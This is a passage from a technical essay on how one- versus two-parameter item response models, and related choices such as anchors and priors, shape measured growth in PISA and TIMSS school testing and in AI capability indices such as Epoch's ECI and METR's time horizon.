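The items on which a system scores near 50% count most in this average. As systems improve, the weight therefore moves to harder items even if the suite stays the same. Suppose a system takes both A, with a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0, and B, with a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 2. The multiplier is then 1.07 at an ability of 0 and 1.70 at an ability of 2. A suite whose items get steadily steeper would bend the trend gradually, with no visible break at the date of any new benchmark.

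Educational researchers have studied this effect in *vertical scaling*, which puts tests for successive school years on one scale. Humphry (2018), in *The Impact of Levels of Discrimination on Vertical Equating*, showed by simulation that high or low discrimination causes systematic error in Rasch links between tests, which does not average out as the number of test takers grows.

The effect on the trend can still be small. Fischer and colleagues simulated pupils whose average ability rose by 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 logits between tests, with item slopes that varied around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.14. The Rasch model mostly underestimated the averages, but always by less than 10%, and by more than 5% in only two conditions. Errors built up from test to test only when three anchors linked the tests. This is roughly consistent with the multiplier, since the average of three such slopes typically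 differs from 1 by about 8%, and the average of 25 by about 3%. In two of the three links with three anchors, the anchors' slopes averaged 0.93 and 0.95. With nine anchors, the slopes averaged between 1.01 and 1.03 in every link, and the Rasch model no longer consistently underestimated ability.

Guessing has a similar effect because it flattens an item's curve for weaker test takers. In *Anchors aweigh*, Waterbury and DeMars (2021) simulated answers with guessing and fitted the Rasch model to them. Growth estimates were unbiased when there was no true growth or no guessing, but became too low as both increased. Easy anchors produced less bias than hard ones, as expected if guessing matters most when test takers seldom know the answer. The multiplier would also leave zero growth unchanged, which is consistent with the lack of bias there.

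Measured growth on real school tests also depends on the choice of items. Student, Briggs and Davis (2025), in *Growth across Grades and Common Item Grade Alignment in Vertical Scaling*, found that common items from the upper of two grades tended to imply the most growth. Those items also seemed more likely to make scores incomparable between grades, so an analyst cannot trust a link just because it shows the most growth.

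Differences in item slope can distort a trend even when every item fits the Rasch model. Linacre, in *Item Discrimination and Infit Mean-Squares*, reports that items with central slopes from 0.5 to 1.7 fit the model well by a standard measure, and infers that such differences have no meaningful impact on measurement when the items are reasonably homogeneous. This inference is defensible for a test that mixes steep and shallow items at every level of difficulty, but it is a poor guide to a trend. If a suite of items with slopes of 0.5 were replaced by one with slopes of 1.7, measured growth would rise 3.4-fold even if the rate of real progress stayed the same, and every item might still pass the fit check.

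### Growth in the two-parameter model

Estimating the slopes removes this bias, provided that the curves have the assumed shape, but every error in a slope then becomes an error in growth. Regularisation reduces the second problem at the cost of bringing back some of the first. Take a log-normal prior centred on a slope of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, used a prior of this general form in simulations. With 100 questions, the logarithm of the estimated slope is ln 2 = 0.69 with a variance of 0.18, and the prior pulls it to

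0.69 × 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.18) = 0.40

This corresponds to a slope of 1.5, and later growth becomes 2/1.5, or about 1.3.

| Model | Questions per benchmark | Slope of B | Later growth (true value 1) | Standard error due to the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-parameter | any number | 1, assumed | 2 | 0 |
| Two-parameter | 100 | 2 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Two-parameter | 1,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.13 |
| Regularised | 100 | 1.50 | 1.34 | 0.33 |
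| Regularised | 1,000 | 1.91 | 1.05 | 0.13 |

With 100 questions, the regularised fit shows a speed-up of about a third when there was none, and its smaller standard error makes that speed-up look better established than it is. With 1,000 questions, the data outweigh the prior and the bias falls to 5%.

The one-parameter model does so badly in the table because B is twice as steep as A. If B's slope were 1.2 and true growth were still 1, the one-parameter estimate of growth would be 1.2, an error of 0.2. With 100 questions, the unregularised two-parameter estimate would have a standard error of about 0.46, and the regularised estimate would typically be off by about 0.28, counting both bias and scatter. The one-parameter model is the most accurate in this case, and the two-parameter model would need more than 500 questions per benchmark to do better. An analyst who expects small differences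 in slope and has little data may reasonably choose one parameter, but has to say how large a difference in slope would overturn the result.

The two-parameter model is also especially sensitive to misfit in steep items. Robitzsch (2022), in *On the Choice of the Item Response Model for Scaling PISA Data*, derived how a wrongly specified curve biases an ability estimate. A two-parameter fit weights each item's misfit in proportion to its slope, while a one-parameter fit weights every item's misfit equally. So if the answers to a steep benchmark leak, the two-parameter model gives the resulting error extra weight because of the same slope that made the benchmark seem informative. Robitzsch treats equal weighting as a possible justification for the one-parameter model even where it fits badly.

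Free slopes also don't help if the curve has the wrong shape. In *IRT Model Misspecification and Measurement of Growth in Vertical Scaling*, Bolt, Deng and Lee (2014) generated answers from the exponent model described earlier for multi-step tasks, then fitted ordinary two- and three-parameter models. The misfit looked negligible but produced an artificial slowdown in growth across school grades.

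The ten-step task from the discussion of item slopes shows how this can happen. Going from 10% to 50% success takes 1.28 units of ability, and going from 50% to 90% takes 1.91, but a logistic curve treats the two stretches as equal. If ability grows at a constant rate, a two-parameter model of this one task will show growth falling by a third once systems pass 50%. The one-parameter model in the two-benchmark example errs in the opposite direction, so a trend could contain both errors and still look like a straight line.

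### When the choice barely matters

The choice has little effect on a trend if slopes are unrelated to difficulty or release date and many items are in use at any time, because the average slope then stays about the same as the items change. With few items, the average can shift more by chance. Suppose that benchmark slopes vary by 40% around their mean and that an analyst compares growth in two periods, each measured on its own set of equally weighted benchmarks. Chance alone will typically change the ratio of the two average slopes by about 28% with four benchmarks in each period and by 14% with sixteen.

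Testing every system on every item also helps, because no system's estimated ability then depends on which tests it took. In Kang's simulations, plain average scores ranked all the systems correctly when the data were complete. When a third of the results were missing and the items differed widely in difficulty, their rank correlation with the true abilities fell to 0.81 in one scenario, while a two-parameter fit with priors stayed at 0.99 or higher. The simulated answers came from a two-parameter model, which favoured that method. The comparison measured only rankings and did not include a one-parameter fit.

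Even with complete data, a one-parameter model can distort growth if the hard items are also the steep ones. Suppose all five systems in the example took both benchmarks, their true abilities were −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and sampling error were negligible. A joint one-parameter fit would still give yearly gains of 0.95, 1.04, 1.62 and 1.88. The last two gains would average about three quarters more than the first two, although true growth was constant. The systems would still be in the right order, so an analyst who wants only a ranking could safely use either model here.

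The choice of model also tends to matter less when ability changes little, because the multiplier has little growth to act on. *Reanalysis of the German PISA Data* (Robitzsch, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2020) found that moving from a one-parameter to a two-parameter model did not substantially change Germany's trends in PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds. Country averages in PISA usually move little between rounds, and the rounds share items. AI systems improve and move through benchmarks much faster.

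The effect of the choice of model also depends on which statistic is reported. Robitzsch scaled the 2009 PISA results of 26 countries with eleven models, on a scale where students had a standard deviation of 100 points. A country's average reading score differed between models by 2.4 points on average and by 7.7 at most. The uncertainty due to the choice of model was about a quarter as large as the sampling error for country averages, but 84% as large for a country's 90th-percentile score. Reports on AI progress usually follow the best systems at each date, so the result for top students is the closer parallel, though a country's students are a far larger and more varied group than the few leading AI systems.

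### Why a high correlation does not settle the matter

A strong correlation between the two models' abilities, like the 0.977 in the guardrail study by Zhang and colleagues, can hide a large difference in growth, as the two series from the start of the example show:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability with equal slopes | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Ability with B twice as steep | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

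The two rows correlate at 0.985 and put the systems in the same order, but growth doubles after year 2 in the first row and stays constant in the second. The correlation is high because both rows rise by several units over the period, and this shared rise is much larger than the differences caused by their unequal growth rates. Adding more weak and strong systems would widen the range and could raise the correlation further without bringing the growth rates any closer.

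The differences that remain after the best straight-line conversion of the second row into the first are more informative. Here they are 0.4, −0.1, −0.6, −0.1 and 0.4. They are small compared with a total rise of 6 units, but they form a V with its lowest point at year 2, where the two trends diverge. Random disagreement between the models would show no such pattern. An analyst comparing two fits should therefore plot these differences against release date and calculate the slope ratio separately under each model. In this example the ratios are 2 and 1.

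## What happened when school tests changed models

In school testing, researchers have several times fitted two item response models to the same pupils' answers. If nothing else changes, any difference in the results comes from the model. But testing programmes tend to change several things at once, so researchers have to separate the effects.

### PISA's new model and its move to computers

The OECD scaled its PISA school test with a one-parameter model until 2012 and a two-parameter model from 2015. In 2015 it also moved the test from paper to computers and stopped counting unanswered questions at the end of the test as wrong. The OECD does not re-estimate earlier results with the new methods, so its official comparison of 2012 with 2015 uses scores from two different models. It adds the uncertainty from the changes to the margin of error around each trend.

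Between those two rounds, Germany's average science score fell by 15 points, on a scale with a standard deviation of 100 among pupils. The average across OECD countries fell by eight. Robitzsch and colleagues refitted the German pupils' answers under both models to find out whether the new model had caused the fall. They fitted the rounds both jointly and separately, linking the results of the separate fits.

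| Germany's change in points, 2012 to 2015 | Science | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official result | −15 | −8 | +1 |
| One-parameter, joint fit | −15 | −12 | −6 |
| Two-parameter, joint fit | −16 | −13 | −5 |
| One-parameter, separate fits | −16 | −16 | −7 |
| Two-parameter, separate fits | −21 | −13 | −9 |
| One-parameter, joint fit, adjusted for computers | +4 | +2 | +11 |

The choice of model moved the joint results by one point and the separate results by two to five. The standard errors are about six to ten points, so Robitzsch and colleagues conclude that the new model did not cause the decline.

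The switch from paper to computers is a likelier cause. In a 2014 field test, about 1,000 German pupils took the same questions on paper or on a computer, assigned at random within each school. The computer version was harder by 0.23 standard deviations in science, 0.14 in mathematics and 0.13 in reading, although the reading difference could be due to chance. Correcting for this turns the fall in science into a small rise. The correction may be too large, because field tests are run under slightly different conditions from the main study. Even so, the switch to computers appears to have mattered far more than the change of model.

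Whether the model's effect is small depends on the question. In the separate fits for science, the two-parameter model adds five points to the decline, which is less than one standard error but makes the decline about a third larger. Estimates of how much a trend speeds up or slows down are even less robust. In the joint fits, German reading scores rose by 4 points from 2000 to 2006 and by 22 from 2006 to 2012 under the one-parameter model, and by 8 and then 14 under the two-parameter model. The total gains are close, at 26 and 22 points, but the second gain is 5.5 times the first under the one-parameter model and 1.75 times the first under the two-parameter model. Neither ratio is reliable, because the early gain is so small that an error of a few points would change the ratio greatly.

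The choice of anchor items mattered too. Between 2000 and 2009, the 24 reading questions that appeared in every round became easier for German pupils by 0.28 logits on average. Another 11 questions, used in 2000 and again in 2009 but not in between, became easier by only 0.12. The first group therefore implies more than twice as much progress as the second.

Comparisons that go beyond Germany found similar results for averages. According to Robitzsch and colleagues, earlier work on the 2003 and 2006 rounds found small average differences between the two models, with larger ones for a few countries, especially in reading. Work on the 2015 round found negligible differences in country rankings. Outsiders can make such checks because the data are public. FFT Education Datalab's *Is PISA fundamentally flawed because of the scaling methodology used* (2019) describes a reconstruction of the 2015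 scaling whose country averages correlated at about 0.99 with the official ones.

### Whether the best-fitting model should win

Robitzsch, whose comparison of eleven models on PISA 2009 found larger effects on top pupils' scores than on averages, describes each model by the weight it gives to a correct answer from a pupil of ability θ:

weight = P′(θ) / [P(θ)(1 − P(θ))]

Here P′ is the steepness of the item's curve at that ability. The formula gives the equal weights described earlier for the one-parameter model and the slope weights for the two-parameter model. With a guessing parameter, the weight also depends on the pupil's ability, and a correct answer counts for less if it was probably a guess.

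The two best-fitting models both allowed asymmetrical curves, and the OECD has used neither. Robitzsch does not recommend switching to them. He argues that in a survey that reports to governments, the choice of model determines how much each question counts, and that fit to the data is the wrong basis for that choice. He adds that when researchers compare fit, they often leave out plausible rivals to the model they already prefer.

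Yamamoto and Kulick, in *Scaling Methodology and Procedures for the TIMSS Mathematics and Science Scales*, take the opposite view and want curves that fit as closely as possible. Their reason is that analysts conventionally treat the estimated item parameters as exact when they calculate pupils' scores, so the published margins of error leave out any error from a badly fitting curve. Robitzsch would address this by estimating how much results vary between models and including that variation in the margin of error.

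Robitzsch's case for equal weights is stronger for PISA than for an AI index. PISA's designers choose questions to cover a planned framework, and equal weights preserve that plan. An AI index mostly uses whatever benchmarks exist, so equal weights would preserve a mix that nobody designed. Even for large-scale school assessments, though, there is no consensus on which model to use, according to *Exploring the Multiverse of Analytical Decisions in Scaling Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data*, which uses PISA mathematics data from 2018.

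### TIMSS 1995 under two models

TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, also changed models. Its organisers used a one-parameter model for the published 1995 results. For 1999 they chose a three-parameter model for multiple-choice questions and a two-parameter model for short written answers, mainly because questions differed in how well they separated strong pupils from weak ones. The new models measure this separation with a slope, which ranges from 0.43 to 1.59 across the first eight mathematics questions in the published TIMSS item tables.

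The TIMSS organisers, unlike the OECD, rescaled the 1995 answers before calculating a trend. They then fitted the 1995 and 1999 answers together, using samples of 1,000 pupils per year from each of the 25 countries that took part both times. The two tests shared 48 questions in each subject, about a third of each test. As a check, Yamamoto and Kulick compared each country's 1995 average in the rescaled data with its average in the joint fit. The differences were typically less than a fifth of the standard error, although Iran's mathematics average differed by 4.3 points. Both years' scores in the trend therefore come from the same family of models.

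The rescaling also left two sets of 1995 scores for the same answers. *Cross-National Surveys of Learning Achievement* (Brown, Micklewright and colleagues, 2005) compared them for 38 countries. The ranking of countries by median score hardly changed. South Africa was already last in mathematics, but its median fell by more than 75 points, which widened its gap with the other countries' average from 2.6 to 3.4 standard deviations.

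The distances between countries' scores changed much more than the countries' order did, widening among the weakest pupils and narrowing among the strongest. When two countries' pupils at the 5th percentile were 100 points apart in mathematics under the old model, they were about 158 points apart on average under the new one. At the 95th percentile, a 100-point gap shrank to about 68. The old and new scores correlated very highly at both percentiles, so the correlations alone would not have shown these changes.

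Changing the model also reversed a finding about inequality. Countries with higher median mathematics scores had a wider spread of scores under the one-parameter model (a correlation of +0.79) but a narrower spread under the three-parameter model (−0.58). Across all 38 countries, the spreads estimated under the two models were practically uncorrelated (0.03), though the correlation was 0.70 among OECD countries alone. Science results changed less than mathematics results.

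Brown and colleagues suspect that guessing explains the large changes in the poorest-scoring countries. The new model gives weak pupils less credit for correct answers that may have been guesses, which lowers their scores and separates them further from their stronger classmates. The comparison therefore cannot isolate the effect of free slopes. The new scores also drew on information about pupils' backgrounds and used a slightly different reference group. Yamamoto and Kulick advise against comparing the two sets of scores directly because the reference groups differ. Brown and colleagues reply that this difference would slightly lower the averages and widen the spreads, but would not reorder the countries.

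TIMSS shows how the choice of item response model can change distances on the scale within one year. It doesn't show the effect on growth between years, but growth is also a distance on the scale, so the choice of model could affect it too. The largest changes in TIMSS were at the extremes, and the leading AI systems are at the top of any AI scale.

### Growth from one school year to the next

PISA tests a new group of 15-year-olds each time, so its averages move slowly. Vertical scaling, which links the tests for successive school years, is a closer parallel to measuring AI progress, because pupils improve a lot between school years and take harder tests as they improve.

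Schools also report percentiles and grade equivalents (the school year in which a score is typical). *Test Scaling and Value Added* (2012) points out that these, like raw scores, do not form an interval scale.

Briggs and Weeks (2009), in *The sensitivity of value-added modeling to the creation of a vertical scale*, tested how much results depend on the analyst's choices. They built eight vertical scales from the same set of answers to Colorado's reading tests from 2003 to 2006. The scales combined two choices of model (one-parameter or three-parameter), two ways of linking and two ways of estimating pupils' abilities. A competent testing programme might have used any of the eight.

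Briggs and Weeks then used each scale to estimate how much each school had contributed to its pupils' progress. The choice of scale barely changed the schools' ranking, but it could greatly change the precision of the estimates. Briggs and Weeks had expected the three-parameter model to stretch the scale. Stretching would change the slope ratio only if the amount varied from grade to grade.

Their third choice, the ability estimate, matters even when everyone agrees on the items. A maximum likelihood estimate uses only the pupil's answers. The alternative, called *expected a posteriori*, also uses the distribution of ability in the pupil's group and pulls uncertain estimates towards the group's average. Suppose that true abilities have a standard deviation of 1 in both grade 4 and grade 7, but that the grade 7 test is less precise:

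| | Grade 4 | Grade 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the measurement error | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Spread of maximum likelihood estimates | 1.12 | 1.28 |
| Spread of expected a posteriori estimates | 0.89 | 0.78 |

The spread among pupils appears to grow under the first method and shrink under the second, although the true spread is constant. The first method adds the error to the spread, and the second overcorrects for it.

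### The dispute over scale shrinkage

Researchers argued for years about whether differences in achievement among pupils of the same age actually grow as the pupils get older. By the mid-1980s, scales based on item response models often showed these differences shrinking, a pattern known as *scale shrinkage*, while older methods generally showed them growing.

The main older method was the one that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published in 1925. It assumes that ability follows a bell curve in each grade and converts the share of pupils who solve a question into a position on that curve:

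position = (average ability − difficulty) / spread of ability

If two grades answer the same questions and the positions lie closer together in the upper grade, that grade must have the wider spread.

One explanation for shrinkage is that early programs used joint likelihood, which can give biased results for pupils with very low or very high scores. Williams, Pommerich and Thissen (1998), in *A comparison of developmental scales*, applied Thurstone's method and item response models to the same North Carolina mathematics tests. According to Briggs and Weeks, they were among several groups who suspected that problems in estimating extreme abilities caused the shrinkage. Later studies that used marginal likelihood found no consistent pattern, which supports that explanation.

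Another explanation for shrinkage, where it does occur, is that the tests violate the assumption that they measure a single ability. Briggs and Weeks think this is a likely cause, based on work that Wendy Yen published in 1985. If tests for older pupils draw on more separate skills, each question is less closely related to any one ability. A model with equal slopes can then misrepresent this weaker relationship as a narrower spread of ability.

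In *Reply to Yen, Burket, and Fitzpatrick*, Clemans (1995) defended Thurstone's method against alleged weaknesses and called his critics misinformed.

Better software could not have ended the argument, because the answers do not determine the scale. Frederic Lord, one of the founders of item response theory, pointed out that an analyst can replace θ with e^θ, and each difficulty b with e^b, without changing any prediction. The two-parameter formula becomes

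P = 1 / (1 + (e^b / e^θ)^a)

Suppose two typical grade 4 pupils have abilities of −0.5 and 0.5, and two typical grade 7 pupils have 1.6 and 2.4. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.8 on this scale but grows from about 1 to about 6 on the exponential scale. Whether pupils converge depends on which scale has equal intervals that represent equal amounts of learning, and test answers alone cannot show which one does.

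### How far the school results apply to AI

The choice of model had little effect on PISA trends, but this is weak evidence that it matters as little for AI trends, because AI abilities rise much faster than PISA averages. AI datasets are also much smaller. *Microstate Response Model* (2026) uses between 2.5 and 9.1 million answers per subject from PISA 2015 alone, while the 2025 paper on the Epoch Capabilities Index had 1,324 scores, or about 35 systems per benchmark. In the German field test, at most 125 pupils answered each question in either format, and Robitzsch and colleagues found the sample too small to fit a two-parameter model. The index needs fewer test takers because benchmark averages are less noisy than single answers, but how many fewer is unclear. School research offers limited guidance, because most studies of vertical scaling assume long tests and large samples, according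 to *Effects of Vertical Scaling Methods on Linear Growth Estimation*.

Gaps in the data can distort a trend when they depend on ability. Each TIMSS pupil answers only part of the question pool, but the organisers decide which part, so the gaps are unrelated to how well the pupil would have done. The gaps in AI data can depend on ability, because developers and evaluators choose which benchmarks to run and seldom run the hardest ones on weak older systems. New systems also tend to have few results at first, so a fit with informative priors pulls their estimated abilities towards the middle of the scale, as it does with pupils. This can make the latest progress look slower until more scores arrive.

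The ECI has one advantage over PISA because it fits all its data together. Epoch AI can therefore apply a new model to every past score at once, as the TIMSS organisers did for 1995. The new trend then uses one model throughout, and comparing it with the old trend on the same scores shows how much the change of model altered the measured growth.

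## Judging a reported acceleration in AI capability

Researchers have reported that AI progress sped up in 2024 and again from late 2025. Most of the evidence comes from two-parameter scales, which already allow for differences in slope between benchmarks. Anyone who attributes the reported acceleration to the measurement model therefore has to show another source of error that could affect these scales.

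### The 2024 break in Epoch's index

Ho and colleagues measured growth at the frontier, meaning among systems that set a new record on release. From 2023 onwards, frontier ability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They then modelled the trend as two straight lines meeting at a breakpoint, and fitted both the lines and the date of the breakpoint to the data. The fitted breakpoint was April 2024, with growth of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after, a ratio of 1.95.

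Ho and colleagues counted a speed-up as detected only if the ratio exceeded 2, so this one fell just short. In simulations with moderate noise, their method detected a real doubling within two to three months when all systems sped up. But it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations without any acceleration, a rate that ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. Even if the method detected every real doubling, an alarm would multiply the odds that a doubling had occurred by only about 2.6 (1/0.38). They recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further. Their simulations varied the noise, the size of the speed-up and the share of systems affected, but not the slopes of newer benchmarks, so the 38% doesn't include false alarms caused by those slopes.

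Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a more careful test. The analysts fitted eight trend curves to the data up to a certain date, checked how well each predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated this. They tested the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of maths benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML V2. A single straight line gave the best predictions for WeirdML V2. For the other three measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning systems, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for the rest. The reasoning systems started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

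This procedure guards against mistaking noise for a bend in the trend, but it assumes the ability estimates are accurate. If the item response model had introduced a bend into those estimates, a curve with a bend would still predict them best.

In an update based on data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimates frontier growth at 14.2 points a year for reasoning systems and 6.4 for the others, a ratio of 2.2. The line for reasoning systems also starts 4.7 points above the other line in September 2024, a jump equal to about nine months of growth at the slower rate. Ho and colleagues used two lines that have to meet, which cannot represent a jump. This may be why their breakpoint came five months before the first reasoning systems.

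The slower rate depends heavily on GPT-4. It is the only one of the ten record-setting non-reasoning systems from before 2024, so it has far more influence on the line than any other. Its score is 126.2, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. Refitting the line to Epoch AI's published scores, with the other nine held fixed, gives:

| Treatment of GPT-4 | Non-reasoning growth, points a year | Slope ratio |
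|---|---|---|
| Published score | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| Bottom of its 90% interval | 8.8 | 1.6 |
| Left out | 10.8 | 1.3 |

Excluding GPT-4 entirely would be a mistake, because no other system beat its score in 2023 and the trend should include that slow year. But frontier growth was already faster in 2024, before reasoning systems became dominant, and the size of the reported acceleration depends on how accurately the index estimates GPT-4's capability.

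### Whether steeper benchmarks explain the break

The index began rising faster at about the time reasoning systems appeared, but researchers were also releasing many new benchmarks then, mostly in maths, programming and multi-step reasoning. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis argues that these tests suited the new systems and may have biased the scale towards their strengths. The newer benchmarks are also about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones, or twice as steep without regularisation.

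Steeper benchmark slopes alone do not produce an acceleration in a two-parameter trend, because the model divides them out. If later benchmarks were 1.5 times as steep, a one-parameter model would have raised Ho and colleagues' slope ratio from 1.95 to roughly 2.9. The estimate is rough because old and new benchmarks were in use together for part of the period, but it suggests that the choice of model could determine whether the measured rate of progress doubles or triples.

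The regularised fit could still have underestimated the slopes of the newer benchmarks. If they are really twice as steep as the older ones and the fit estimated them as 1.5 times as steep, it overstated later growth by a third, and the ratio of 1.95 falls to about 1.5. The newer benchmarks would have to be about 2.9 times as steep as the older ones to remove the speed-up. The unregularised figure is not clearly better, because chance can inflate the slopes of benchmarks that few systems have taken.

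Lewis's objection is stronger if the benchmarks changed in what they measure. Suppose that a system's logit on an old benchmark is 0.8 times its knowledge plus 0.2 times its reasoning, minus a constant, and that the weights are reversed on a new benchmark. Knowledge grows by 1 unit a year and reasoning by 2, and neither changes pace. Logits then rise by 1.2 a year on old benchmarks and by 1.8 on new ones. Whether the fit finds a speed-up depends on which bridging models took both kinds of benchmark:

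| Bridging models | Difference on old benchmarks | Difference on new benchmarks | Estimated slope ratio, new to old | Measured growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successive generations, one year apart | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.2, then 1.2 |
| Large and small versions from one year, 1 unit apart in both skills | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2, then 1.8 |

With successive generations, the shift towards reasoning appears as a steeper slope in the fit, which removes it from the measured trend. With large and small versions from the same year, the fitted slopes are equal and the measured trend speeds up by 50%, although neither skill sped up. The rise in slopes that Lewis found is therefore a sign that the fit removed at least part of any shift from the trend. Any part that remained would not show up in the slopes.

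Reasoning itself may also have sped up. If both skills grew by 1 unit a year until 2024 and reasoning then grew by 3, measured overall growth would rise to 1.4 units a year with the old weights and 2.6 with the new ones. Each figure is correct for its own mix of skills. Epoch AI acknowledges that the three measures that accelerated mostly cover maths and programming, where computers can check answers automatically and developers have concentrated their training. Progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

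Assuming the wrong shape for the item response curves could also bend the measured trend. This could happen, for example, if single questions were replaced by multi-step tasks, whose curves are steepest at low scores.

Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. The cut-off at 2024 was arbitrary, the averages gave every benchmark equal weight, and Lewis had to look up some release dates by hand. The slopes would also rise if benchmarks had become more discriminating and the fit had correctly captured the change. Very easy and very hard benchmarks may only appear to have shallow slopes, because most tested systems score near the top or bottom of them.

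Lewis finds some support in WeirdML, which has a low slope and showed no acceleration. A fixed set of tasks is a useful comparison because newly added benchmarks cannot distort its trend. But WeirdML V2 gives a system only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning systems, so an acceleration would be hard to detect. Its absence is weak evidence that the acceleration seen elsewhere comes from the measurements.

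The maths index draws mainly on four benchmarks. The only one from before 2024, MATH Level 5, has a slope 30% to 40% lower than the others. Lewis thinks this index bends less than the ECI, as expected if the bend grows with the change in slopes, but admits this may be wishful thinking. Epoch AI fitted the index to individual questions, each with its own slope, so a difference in average slope should not bend it unless the estimates are wrong or the questions measure different skills.

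OpenAI has published its models' *log-perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen, which uses no benchmark questions. OpenAI measured it before the later training that turns a model into a reasoning system. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that this measure barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved sharply up to GPT-6.2. OpenAI's benchmark gains in 2024 and 2025 must therefore have come mostly from later training and longer reasoning. This makes it plausible that the break reflects a real gain in reasoning, but it does not show how far the gain extends beyond the kinds of task in the new benchmarks. The perplexity series also has problems, including a small test sample and a possible change in how OpenAI divided the text into units.

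### METR's time horizon

METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long people need for it, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. METR fits this curve:

P = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, h is the system's horizon and α is its slope. Log h is the ability and log t is the difficulty. A system with a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length has a 77% chance of success on a 15-minute task and a 23% chance on a four-hour task. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which would be about 12 minutes for this system. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that both horizons come from the same curve.

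Because METR measures difficulty in human time, it can add new tasks without anchor items. But to do this, it has to assume that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI systems by the same amount, whether the task takes a minute or a day.

The horizon and the ECI are closely related. Ho and colleagues found that a system's ability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of its horizon (R² = 0.85). According to Epoch AI, 5 ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon when the ECI launched. At that ratio, the current growth of 14 points a year means the horizon doubles about every four months.

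The ECI and METR's time horizon also both rose faster from 2024. METR's researchers found that the horizon's doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four, which would make growth 1.75 times as fast. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration in the ECI in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in the time horizon in October 2024.

These comparisons depend on using the logarithm of the horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 has one of 719. The gain is 1.3 doublings, but in minutes it is larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis uses this example to argue that the horizon cannot be proportional to capability.

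Lewis also suspects that the 2024 speed-up comes from the way METR combined its tasks. The shortest quarter are Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), which are single steps of programming work, and most of the rest are longer HCAST tasks. The systems' total scores began to rise faster at about 25%, where the short tasks end and the long ones begin. If the long tasks separate systems more sharply, steady progress could appear to speed up when systems reach them. In that case the ECI and the time horizon would share a measurement error, and their agreement would not confirm that progress sped up.

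There is evidence that the two sets differ. METR's single curve predicts more success on short tasks than systems achieve, and the trend in METR's original paper was steeper when the researchers used HCAST alone. Lewis also reports that Opus 4.6's horizon falls by about 25% when its failures on short tasks are all changed to successes. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it passes 50% at a shorter task length.

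However, that error is too small to explain the reported break. The horizon, the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, does not depend on how steep the items are, so a difference in slopes changes the measured horizon only by distorting the single fitted curve. A 25% fall in the horizon is about 0.4 of a doubling, or less than two months of progress at a doubling every four months. The reported change in doubling time from seven months to four adds about 1.3 doublings every year.

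A larger bend could arise if doubling the time a task takes humans adds less difficulty among long tasks than among short ones. If ability rises by 1 logit a year, the horizon doubles once a year when each doubling of task time adds 1 logit of difficulty, and twice a year when it adds half a logit.

This effect has a limit if long tasks are chains of equally hard, independent steps. When the log-odds of completing each step rise steadily, the horizon's growth rate eventually reaches 1.4 times (2 ln 2) what it was when the horizon was one step long. Nearly nine-tenths of that increase occurs by the time the horizon is ten steps long. Under Ho and colleagues' conversion, GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in 2023, so if a single step takes seconds, most of this effect was over before 2024. Real tasks are less regular, but simple chaining does not easily explain a ratio of 1.75 in 2024.

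METR's newer Time Horizon 1.1 suite, from January 2026, has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14, according to Metavert. Epoch AI used this suite in its April 2026 test and still found an acceleration. But with only 14 or 31 tasks that long, a few unusual ones can noticeably change the measured horizons of the best systems.

### Anthropic's index and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI from internal and public benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. In April 2026 it published a system card, a report on a system's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. The index covered about 300 systems, but the link to public data was sparse and few benchmarks were hard enough to measure a system at that level. Mythos Preview came out well above the earlier trend, and Anthropic calculated slope ratios for different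 breakpoints:

| Breakpoint | Growth before, points a year | Growth after, points a year | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The range is wide because little data lies beyond each breakpoint. Mythos Preview came out 61 days after Opus 4.6, so with the later breakpoint, a single two-month jump determines the growth rate. A 1-point error in Mythos Preview's score would change that rate by about 6 points a year. If its true score were 3 points lower, a typical margin of error for leading systems on Epoch AI's public index, the ratio would fall from 4.3 to about 3.1.

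The slopes of the hardest benchmarks add further uncertainty. The ratio of 1.86 would reflect steady growth if the benchmarks that separate the newest systems were 1.86 times as steep as the fit assumes. An error that large would be surprising across many well-tested benchmarks, but it is more plausible when only a few are hard enough to separate those systems.

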